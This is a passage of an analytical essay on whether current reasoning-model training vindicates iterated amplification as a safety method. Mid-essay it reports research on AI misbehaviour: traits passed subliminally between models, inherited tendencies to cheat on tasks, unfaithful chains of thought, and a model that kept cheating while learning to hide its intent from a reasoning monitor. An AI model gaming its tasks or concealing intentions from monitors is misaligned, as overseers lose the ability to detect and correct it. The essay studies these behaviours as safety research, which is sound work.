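In those experiments, the unsafe behaviour was absent at the start and grew during training. A student can also pick up a trait that its teacher already has, from data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before training.

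The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. IDA and self-distillation both use a closely related teacher and student, so this restriction offers them little protection.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA trains a model by learning a small addition to its weights, which stay fixed. The rank of this addition limits how complex it can be. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

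The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A Qwen model originally mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, this rose to as much as 50.4 per cent if the model had its default system prompt during both training and testing. If the researchers removed the prompt for the test, the figure never exceeded 13.1 per cent.

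Number lists may therefore pose little risk to developers who train all of a model's weights. But Nief and colleagues mainly studied simple preferences in small open models. They couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning method, with which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect.

Readable reasoning may be a more important route. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks. They kept only the chains of thought from attempts without cheating, and trained a second model on them without the instruction. The second model still inherited a tendency to cheat, plausibly because the chains of thought contained thoughts about cheating.

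STaR and DeepSeek-R1 also trained on reasoning that had led to acceptable answers. A filter that checks only the answers can let through habits in the reasoning, and reading the text may not catch them either. In another experiment that Forethought describes, a student model picked up its teacher's positive attitude towards a subject even though the data had been filtered by other language models that had been told which subject to look for.

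According to Forethought, training a model on its predecessor's text teaches it to be the kind of entity that would write such text. Forethought expects that developers can override narrow, easily noticed behaviour by writing training data against it. General attitudes and goals could be much harder to change. Honesty might pass down a chain of models just as cheating might, so inheritance could help IDA as well as harm it.

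### When good behaviour carries over

Developers already use distillation to make models safer, often successfully. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can weaken a model's safety. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) restored it using the model's own outputs. They steered the model towards refusing harmful requests, filtered the responses with a separate safety model and trained the original model on the ones that passed. Small Qwen3 models and the distilled versions of R1 became substantially safer and kept competitive reasoning scores.

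Lee and colleagues also proved that training a model on its own accepted answers changes its predictions less than any other way of training it to give only answers that pass the filter. A teacher with a different style changes the student in ways that safety doesn't require. Ma and colleagues had found that teachers related to the student have a similar advantage in teaching mathematics.

*ThinkSafe* and the progressive misalignment experiments both trained models on their own safe answers, with opposite results. *ThinkSafe* used prompts meant to draw out safety reasoning, filtered the responses and generated its training data with a frozen model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept updating the teacher and didn't filter out unsafe answers. A filter might have slowed the decline once unsafe answers appeared, but it couldn't have prevented the decline from starting, because the early answers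 were safe.

Other methods rely on the content of the teacher's prompt. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the teacher a written safety policy, and the student learns to follow the policy without seeing it. The same kind of self-distillation made models less safe when the teacher's prompt contained "Excellent", so the algorithm alone doesn't determine whether safety improves.

In *EOPSA* (2026), a student surpassed its teacher on safety within 200 steps, even though the teacher had extra safety guidance. The training concentrated on the parts of an answer that mattered for safety, so the student didn't have to copy the teacher's hesitations. Yudkowsky's worry about inexact copies assumes that whatever gets lost is valuable, but the teacher's hesitations were not valuable here.

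The same experiment shows why a good first round is weak evidence about later ones. The researchers periodically replaced the teacher with the improved student, much as IDA would. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the average reasoning score from 60.5 to 55.4 per cent and a programming score from 31.1 to 25.9. This loss of ability would also make the model a weaker overseer.

Students don't always become as safe as their teacher, however. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* reports a safety gap between them that the teacher's capability didn't fully explain. Some students gave unsafe answers although they could have given safe ones, and the researchers traced part of this to habits of the base model that distillation hadn't fully removed. Sampling several answers and discarding those that most resembled the base model's behaviour made the students safer.

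Distillation for ordinary purposes can improve some kinds of behaviour and worsen others, which a single measure of alignment would hide. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary models trained to follow instructions. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave toxic answers 20.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for the ordinary models. The rate of stereotyping was 10.5 per cent for the distilled models and 4.9 per cent for the ordinary ones. But in one type of privacy attack, the distilled models leaked private information 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.5 per cent for the ordinary models.

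*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless data can make a safe student less safe, depending on how the prompts are formatted. The loss of safety was minimal when only the teacher's prompts were formatted as a chat, but consistent when the student's were. In the second case, the student also became worse at internally distinguishing harmful from harmless requests.

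How a model first became safe may matter even more. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), safety acquired during pre-training survives later fine-tuning, whereas safety added afterwards can wear away even when the new data is harmless. IDA's first model was meant to behave well from the start, but most current models get their safety training near the end, which may make their safety more likely to wear away in further rounds of distillation.

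### Reading the chain of thought

The people in an HCH tree exchange questions and answers in ordinary language, so an outsider could in principle read their reasoning. IDA's trained models would have been much harder to inspect, because distillation produces a model that need not think anything like HCH, as *Paul's research agenda FAQ* explains. Getting useful information out of that model's thinking was one of the agenda's main open problems. Reasoning models give an overseer a written record of much of their thinking, which Christiano couldn't count on in 2018.

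A chain of thought is most useful if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints about the answers into test questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reinforcement learning on outcomes made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

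Even unfaithful reasoning can reveal a good deal. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), GPT-4o monitored a stronger model that was learning to program, and caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions. A hint can influence an answer without much reasoning, but complicated cheating usually takes some planning, and the model often wrote its plan down.

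OpenAI then penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention, so the monitor missed the cheating.

This is a warning for IDA, which planned severe penalties for any sign of subversive thinking. Christiano's auditor would have been stronger than the model and had some access to its internal workings, whereas GPT-4o was weaker and saw only text. But if Christiano's auditor still missed some kinds of bad intention, harsh penalties would favour the kinds it missed.

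Reasoning can also be readable but bad. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Yong and Bach (2026), who found that models can reason themselves out of their safety training after learning to reason on harmless problems. In such cases, an overseer can see what is going wrong, but only if they read the reasoning.

In the discussion of Demski's argument about o1, one commenter ranked four designs from safest to least safe: a language model with little reinforcement learning inside a larger human-built system; long chains of thought with measures to keep them faithful; long chains of thought without such measures; and models that think without text. The commenter expected the less safe designs to be more capable, so companies would keep moving towards less readable ones. Another participant thought it would be hard to move models away from ordinary language, because their reasoning relies heavily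 on what they learned from human text.

IDA would have removed much of the written reasoning. When A[3] produces in one step what would otherwise take 1,111 answers, no model writes those answers, so nobody can read them. The looped models described earlier have the same drawback, because their extra computation happens between words. Most current recipes produce long chains of thought that can be inspected, but training that shortens them gives up part of this advantage. Cutting the dead ends from a transcript could also remove the passages where a monitor would have noticed a bad idea.

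### An argument that connects the rounds

IDA's fifth feature was an argument, with stated premises, that each round would preserve alignment. The companies whose recipes appear in earlier sections have not made such an argument. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA explain repeated training and distillation mainly in terms of ability, cost and convenience. Some of their models learn from a safety teacher, but using one doesn't specify what must remain true of every model in the sequence. OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's constitution describe how a model should behave, but neither explains why good behaviour should survive any number of rounds.

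The progressive misalignment experiments are a clear counterexample to the simplest form of the premise, that a safe model remains safe if it learns only from itself and harmless extra information. They don't show how often the premise fails in ordinary training. *ThinkSafe* and *EOPSA* show that distillation can preserve or improve safety under some conditions, but they cover too few rounds to support an inductive argument that safety survives repeated distillation.

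Christiano's version of the premise remains untested. It requires an overseer stronger than each new model, a thorough examination of the model's reasons, and a model that tries to correct its own drift. None of the experiments combined all three. A fair test would train a model to defer to its overseer, have people and copies of that model examine each successor, and measure whether errors grow or shrink over many rounds.

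## When does an abandoned idea count as vindicated?

Developers adopted a loop much like IDA's without adopting Christiano's argument that it would keep models aligned. That vindicates IDA if its main claim was about the loop, but not if its main claim was about alignment. Philosophers of science have long debated similar cases, because abandoned scientific ideas have often returned in altered form. Their standards were meant for theories about nature, so they fit IDA, a proposal for building something, only roughly.

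### Recovery through new predictions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, argued that scientists usually work within a research programme rather than testing one hypothesis at a time. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept the law of gravitation and checked their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull the first one off course.

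Supporters could protect any theory this way forever, so Lakatos judged a programme by its revisions. In a progressive programme, new versions predict surprising facts, and some of the predictions come true. In a degenerating one, supporters only explain away what has already happened. Lakatos considered Marxism degenerating because its supporters explained every failed prediction but, in his view, had never successfully predicted anything surprising.

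The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a prediction counts in a research programme's favour only if rival programmes don't make it too, and that a degenerating programme can recover. A long run of failures therefore doesn't rule out an abandoned idea's later vindication.

### Prout's whole numbers

In 1815, the English chemist William Prout noticed that the known atomic weights looked like whole multiples of hydrogen's. He soon suggested that this was because every other atom is a cluster of hydrogen atoms.

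Chlorine didn't fit Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. He gave its atomic weight as exactly 36, but better measurements put it near 35.5. The modern value is about 35.45, on a scale where hydrogen is 1.008, so chlorine weighs about 35.2 times as much as hydrogen.

Prout's supporters blamed impure samples for the measurements that didn't fit his hypothesis. They developed better ways to purify elements, and some of those measurements turned out to be wrong, but chlorine's didn't. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation. Another chemist, Marignac, replied that Stas's experiments were excellent but that the available methods might still be at fault. In 1886 William Crookes correctly suggested that some atomic weights were averages, but his theories about how to separate the components failed.

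The explanation came after 1910 from Ernest Rutherford, Frederick Soddy and their colleagues, who were studying radioactivity. An element can have several isotopes, which are atoms with different masses that behave almost identically in chemical reactions. About 75.8 per cent of natural chlorine atoms are chlorine-35 and 24.2 per cent are chlorine-37, which gives an average of:

0.758 × 35 + 0.242 × 37 = 35.48

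Chlorine's two isotopes have masses of 34.97 and 36.97, which average 35.45 when weighted by abundance. Chemists had spent decades purifying chlorine by chemical methods, which couldn't separate the two. Soddy thought their precise results had turned out to be about as meaningful as the average weight of a collection of full and nearly empty bottles.

The discovery supported much of Prout's idea. Heavy atoms do consist of smaller units that they share with hydrogen, and each isotope has a mass close to a whole number. But the atomic weights Prout wrote about, those of naturally occurring elements, needn't be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Heavier atoms also contain neutrons, which ordinary hydrogen lacks. Even for a single isotope, the rule is only approximate. Thirty-five hydrogen atoms weigh about 0.9 per cent more than one atom of chlorine-35, because forming a nucleus releases energy,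 which reduces its mass.

Prout's hypothesis came back only after scientists changed what they meant by a pure element. The change was legitimate because isotopes are real and physical methods can separate them. If scientists had redefined the term only to save the hypothesis, the new definition would not have vindicated it.

Lakatos thought there had never been a rational reason to drop Prout's programme, which is easier to believe if you know about isotopes. He also made the story tidier than the events. In his main text, Prout knows about the anomalies and blames impure samples, but Lakatos admits in a footnote that Prout denied there were any. He did this openly and called it a rational reconstruction. It would be easy to write the history of IDA in the same way, since anyone who knows how reasoning models turned out can find passages from 2018 that seem to predict them.

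Heliocentrism changed much less when it returned. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, and most ancient astronomers rejected the idea. Copernicus revived it in 1543. Later astronomers dropped his circular orbits but kept the core claim, which still meant what Aristarchus had meant by it. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Nobody detected this important evidence until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted the theory.

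### Which part deserves the credit?

A theory can make impressive predictions and still be wrong about its central claim. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, by the philosopher Larry Laudan (1981), uses nineteenth-century theories of light as an example. Augustin Fresnel treated light as waves in a substance called the ether. His theory implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which sounded absurd until an experiment found the spot. But physicists now believe the ether does not exist.

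Laudan also gave examples of theories that were about things that exist but still failed for long periods. Prout's hypothesis failed for most of the nineteenth century, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents failed for some thirty years. By the same reasoning, neither Ought's disappointing experiments nor the success of reasoning models settles whether IDA's central idea was right.

Two other philosophers, Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, argued that a theory's success supports only the parts that helped produce it. Kitcher called these parts working and the rest idle. Psillos argued that the ether theory of light needed something to carry the waves, but that it didn't have to be a material substance. On this view, the useful part of the ether survives in the modern electromagnetic field.

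P. Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objected that it is much easier to see afterwards which parts a theory needed. James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the electromagnetic theory of light, insisted that energy can't travel between two bodies without a material substance to hold it. He knew the theory as well as anyone, but he misjudged which part it needed. So Stanford wanted a test that scientists could apply before they know which parts will survive.

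This problem is easier in machine learning than in historical cases like Maxwell's use of the ether, because researchers can remove one part of a method and run it again. When Hiratsuka and colleagues left the extra effort out of the practice stage of their robot loop, most of the improvement in the score with eight proposals remained.

### Two readings of IDA's hard core

IDA can mean the training claim that a system becomes far more capable through repeated rounds in which extra effort strengthens it and a fast model learns the result. It can also mean the safety claim that every round preserves alignment without any outside reward, as long as each overseer is stronger than the model it trains.

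The 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues is good evidence for the training reading. It introduced IDA as a source of training signals for tasks too large for a person to demonstrate or judge. Its experiments measured only how well and how efficiently the loop learned. It also compared IDA with expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero, neither of which is a safety method. On this reading, the hard core has survived, since developers now routinely strengthen models and train on the results.

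But the paper's abstract also distinguishes IDA from expert iteration by its lack of an external reward function. Without that difference, the makers of AlphaGo Zero deserve just as much credit for the claim about training. Christiano took little credit for it in his comments on Nguyen's explainer.

The explanations Christiano's supporters wrote for a wider audience fit the safety reading better. Cotra treated it as a necessary premise that both steps preserve alignment, and Zhu warned readers not to reduce IDA to the loop alone. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if oversight or reliability proved impossible. He made no such commitment about the loop's effect on ability.

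Lakatos defines the hard core as whatever supporters protect when something goes wrong. When its trees of subtasks grew too large, Ought switched from building answers to judging them. When Christiano lost confidence in IDA, he looked for other algorithms but stayed interested in AI systems that help people evaluate harder and harder answers. Both treated the loop and its decompositions as adjustable and tried to keep human judgement, which favours the safety reading.

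Lakatos's test is hard to apply here, however, because Newton's followers protected a claim they believed, while Christiano and Ought may only have protected a goal. By early 2018, Christiano thought that IDA needed more fundamental ingredients. A person can keep wanting human oversight of powerful AI without believing that any known method provides it. If Christiano and Ought protected only a goal, IDA had a lasting aim and changing methods, but perhaps no hard core in Lakatos's sense.

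The two readings also need different evidence. Better scores on harder problems support the training reading. A high score in mathematics has almost no bearing on the safety reading, which is about what later models do in situations that no earlier model has faced, including how they judge their own successors.

In Kitcher's terms, the safety claim has so far been an idle part. R1 would solve just as many problems if DeepSeek's engineers thought the claim was false, so its success is not evidence for or against the claim. To find out whether the claim can help predict how models behave, researchers would have to train one series of models with increasingly strong overseers and another without them, then compare their behavior.

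### Did IDA predict anything that expert iteration didn't?

Prout's hypothesis passes Lakatos's test quite well. If atoms had no common building blocks, we would have no reason to expect isotopes to have masses close to whole numbers.

IDA's case is weaker. It implied that a model could improve by learning to reproduce the results of its own extra effort, and models have done so. But expert iteration implied this too, and AlphaGo Zero had already demonstrated it by the time Christiano and colleagues published their paper. The success of this training loop therefore doesn't count in IDA's favour under the rule about rival programmes.

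The two schemes make different predictions about tasks with no outside score. A game has a winner, and the program for library fees has tests, so expert iteration could work on either. For the memo about the tram line, it would first need a source for the score. IDA's proposal was to have a person working with assistants supply the score. The prediction was that a model trained on her judgements would write better memos than one trained on judgements she made alone, and that the model's help would then improve her next judgements further.

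To test this, researchers would need a measure of quality that isn't used in training. They could use questions that experts can answer and the overseers can't, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for testing oversight methods. The experiments described earlier each test only part of the prediction. Jain and colleagues showed that people and an AI system together can rate answers better than either alone, but they didn't train a model on the ratings. OpenAI's work on book summaries came closer, because the model's summaries of short passages helped people judge its summaries of longer ones, but summarising is unusually easy to split up. DeepSeekMath-V2 did strengthen its judge from round to round, but only for proofs, where mathematicians mostly agree about what is correct.

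Christiano and colleagues expected that on realistic tasks, as in their puzzles, a model would need far fewer examples to learn how to split questions than to learn how to answer them. This could still be true, but it may matter less than it seemed to in 2018, because Gandhi and colleagues' model learned to delegate from rewards for completing tasks, without human examples of how to divide them.

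One expectation has already failed. Ought hoped that participants would develop good strategies for asking questions as they gained experience, and they didn't.

Lakatos wouldn't have written off a programme for having open problems. Newton started with a single planet and a Sun the size of a point, knew that this model was false, and planned the more realistic ones that would replace it. Christiano also anticipated many of his difficulties, and proposed reliability amplification and security amplification to deal with two of them. But Newton's improved models led to predictions that astronomers could confirm. For example, Edmond Halley used the theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it did. Christiano's additions have had no comparable success with capable models and real overseers. IDA still has a plan for further research, which Lakatos valued, but he also required some of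 a programme's new predictions to come true.

### Does vindication require descent?

Rutherford and Soddy weren't trying to defend Prout's idea. Lakatos called their discovery a side effect of progress in a distant research programme, and remarked that Prout's followers never thought of building powerful centrifuges to separate elements. Prout was still right that heavy atoms have smaller parts in common, so an idea can be correct even if the people who establish it owe nothing to the person who proposed it.

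Whether IDA influenced OpenAI's o1 is uncertain. The answer affects how much credit Christiano deserves for the results, but not whether his claims were true. If OpenAI researchers chose to train on long reasoning because they knew about IDA, then IDA was useful as a guide, whether or not its safety argument held up. Lakatos called this kind of usefulness heuristic power and counted it in a programme's favour.

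A technique can also descend from an idea that was wrong. Chemists inherited furnaces and distillation equipment from alchemists, and nobody takes this as evidence that alchemists could turn lead into gold. Similarly, even a document showing that o1's designers had worked directly from Christiano's essays would not support the safety reading.

But if correctness is enough, the original claim has to be definite enough to fail. Prout's hypothesis implied that atomic weights were whole numbers, so chlorine's 35.45 was a problem for its supporters for decades. No comparable result could count against "strengthen, distil, repeat", which describes AlphaGo Zero, STaR and even a student who rewrites her own lecture notes. A looser description of IDA is easier to vindicate, but its vindication is less informative.

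### When a problem disappears along with its theory

Thomas Kuhn observed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that a successful new theory may leave out questions the old one was supposed to answer. Eighteenth-century chemists wanted to know why some substances are acids and others are metals or burn easily. The theory of phlogiston, a supposed ingredient of metals and things that burn, explained why metals are so much alike. Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry dropped phlogiston and lost that explanation. Chemists adjusted their standards, and for much of the nineteenth century they didn't fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. The question returned with quantum mechanics, and chemists can now explain the colours of many substances.

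Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. *On correspondence* (Hartmann, 2002) quotes a summary of Kuhn's view that distinguishes lost explanations from lost problems. The problem IDA addressed is an example of the second kind, at least in the published recipes for reasoning models. Christiano started from tasks that nobody can demonstrate or judge. RLVR made rapid progress on tasks a program can check, and scores on those tasks became a standard measure of success. A developer can now publish a long technical report without explaining why good behaviour should survive another round of training, and few readers will think anything is missing.

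The philosopher Heinz Post, whose work Hartmann reviews, thought that a good new theory keeps the well-confirmed part of the old one, so serious losses hardly ever happen. He found a single exception in 300 years, quantum mechanics, and blamed the theory rather than his principle. By Post's standard, the move from IDA to RLVR lost nothing, because nobody had confirmed IDA's safety argument. Developers didn't throw away a working solution, but an unsolved problem can also be forgotten. The problem that IDA's safety argument addressed remains, even though RLVR can work without solving it.

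Parts of the idea are still being studied. Google DeepMind works on amplified oversight, and Bowkis and colleagues write about the flaws in the available methods. The idea is missing most from reports on how companies train their models.

### Quiet replacement

A stronger complaint is that the technique has replaced the safety proposal while keeping its name. Someone who remembers iterated amplification as an AI safety method may hear that a company uses it and assume the company has dealt with the problem the method was meant to solve.

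In his review, Hartmann lists several ways an old theory can live on in a new one, and treats shared vocabulary as one of the weakest. "Mass", for example, means something different in Einstein's physics than in Newton's. The meaning of "distillation" has changed in a similar way. In Zhu's account of IDA, it included questions about the model's reasons and random audits by a stronger overseer, whereas for DeepSeek's R1 it mostly meant training on filtered text.

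Deep Cogito is the clearest example of the complaint. It called IDA an alignment strategy but published scores that measured only ability. Most other uses of the name don't fit the complaint. Ord presented the loop as a reason for governments to demand more disclosure, and in *AI 2027* it helps produce a dangerously misaligned system. Neither use is reassuring. DeepSeek's first report on R1 doesn't cite IDA, so the name can't have misled anyone there. There is no good evidence that the name "iterated amplification" has made many people worry less.

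The word "alignment" is more likely to cause confusion than the name IDA, because developers use it far more often. NVIDIA's "alignment teacher" was one of several teachers for a single student model. An outsider could easily take the label as an assurance about how that student, and the models trained from it, will behave when they are much more capable. Christiano used "alignment" for a property that every model in the sequence must have. If a replacement is taking place, this change in meaning is probably a bigger cause than the return of the name IDA.

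A defender of current practice could reply that a working technique keeps the original aim achievable. Christiano wanted IDA to be competitive, and developers now have capable assistants and well-tested ways to train a model on the results of extra effort. They could move towards IDA by keeping most of this and replacing the automatic check that supplies the reward with a person who has AI assistants. DeepSeekMath-V2 has shown that extra effort can strengthen a judge as well as the model it judges. The history of Prout's hypothesis is also encouraging, because people with other aims developed the methods that rescued it.

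This is a good reply about the tools, which would have been expensive to build for safety alone and make an experiment on IDA's safety claim much more practical than it was in 2018. But even with better training tools, people still need to learn how to combine small judgements when the evidence overlaps, and how to oversee a model that has learned things they can't look up. Developers also have little commercial reason to change the source of the reward where an automatic check is cheaper and works well. Waiting is also riskier than it was in chemistry, where the colours of compounds could go unexplained for a century without putting anyone at risk, because AI companies are already using today's models to help build the next ones.
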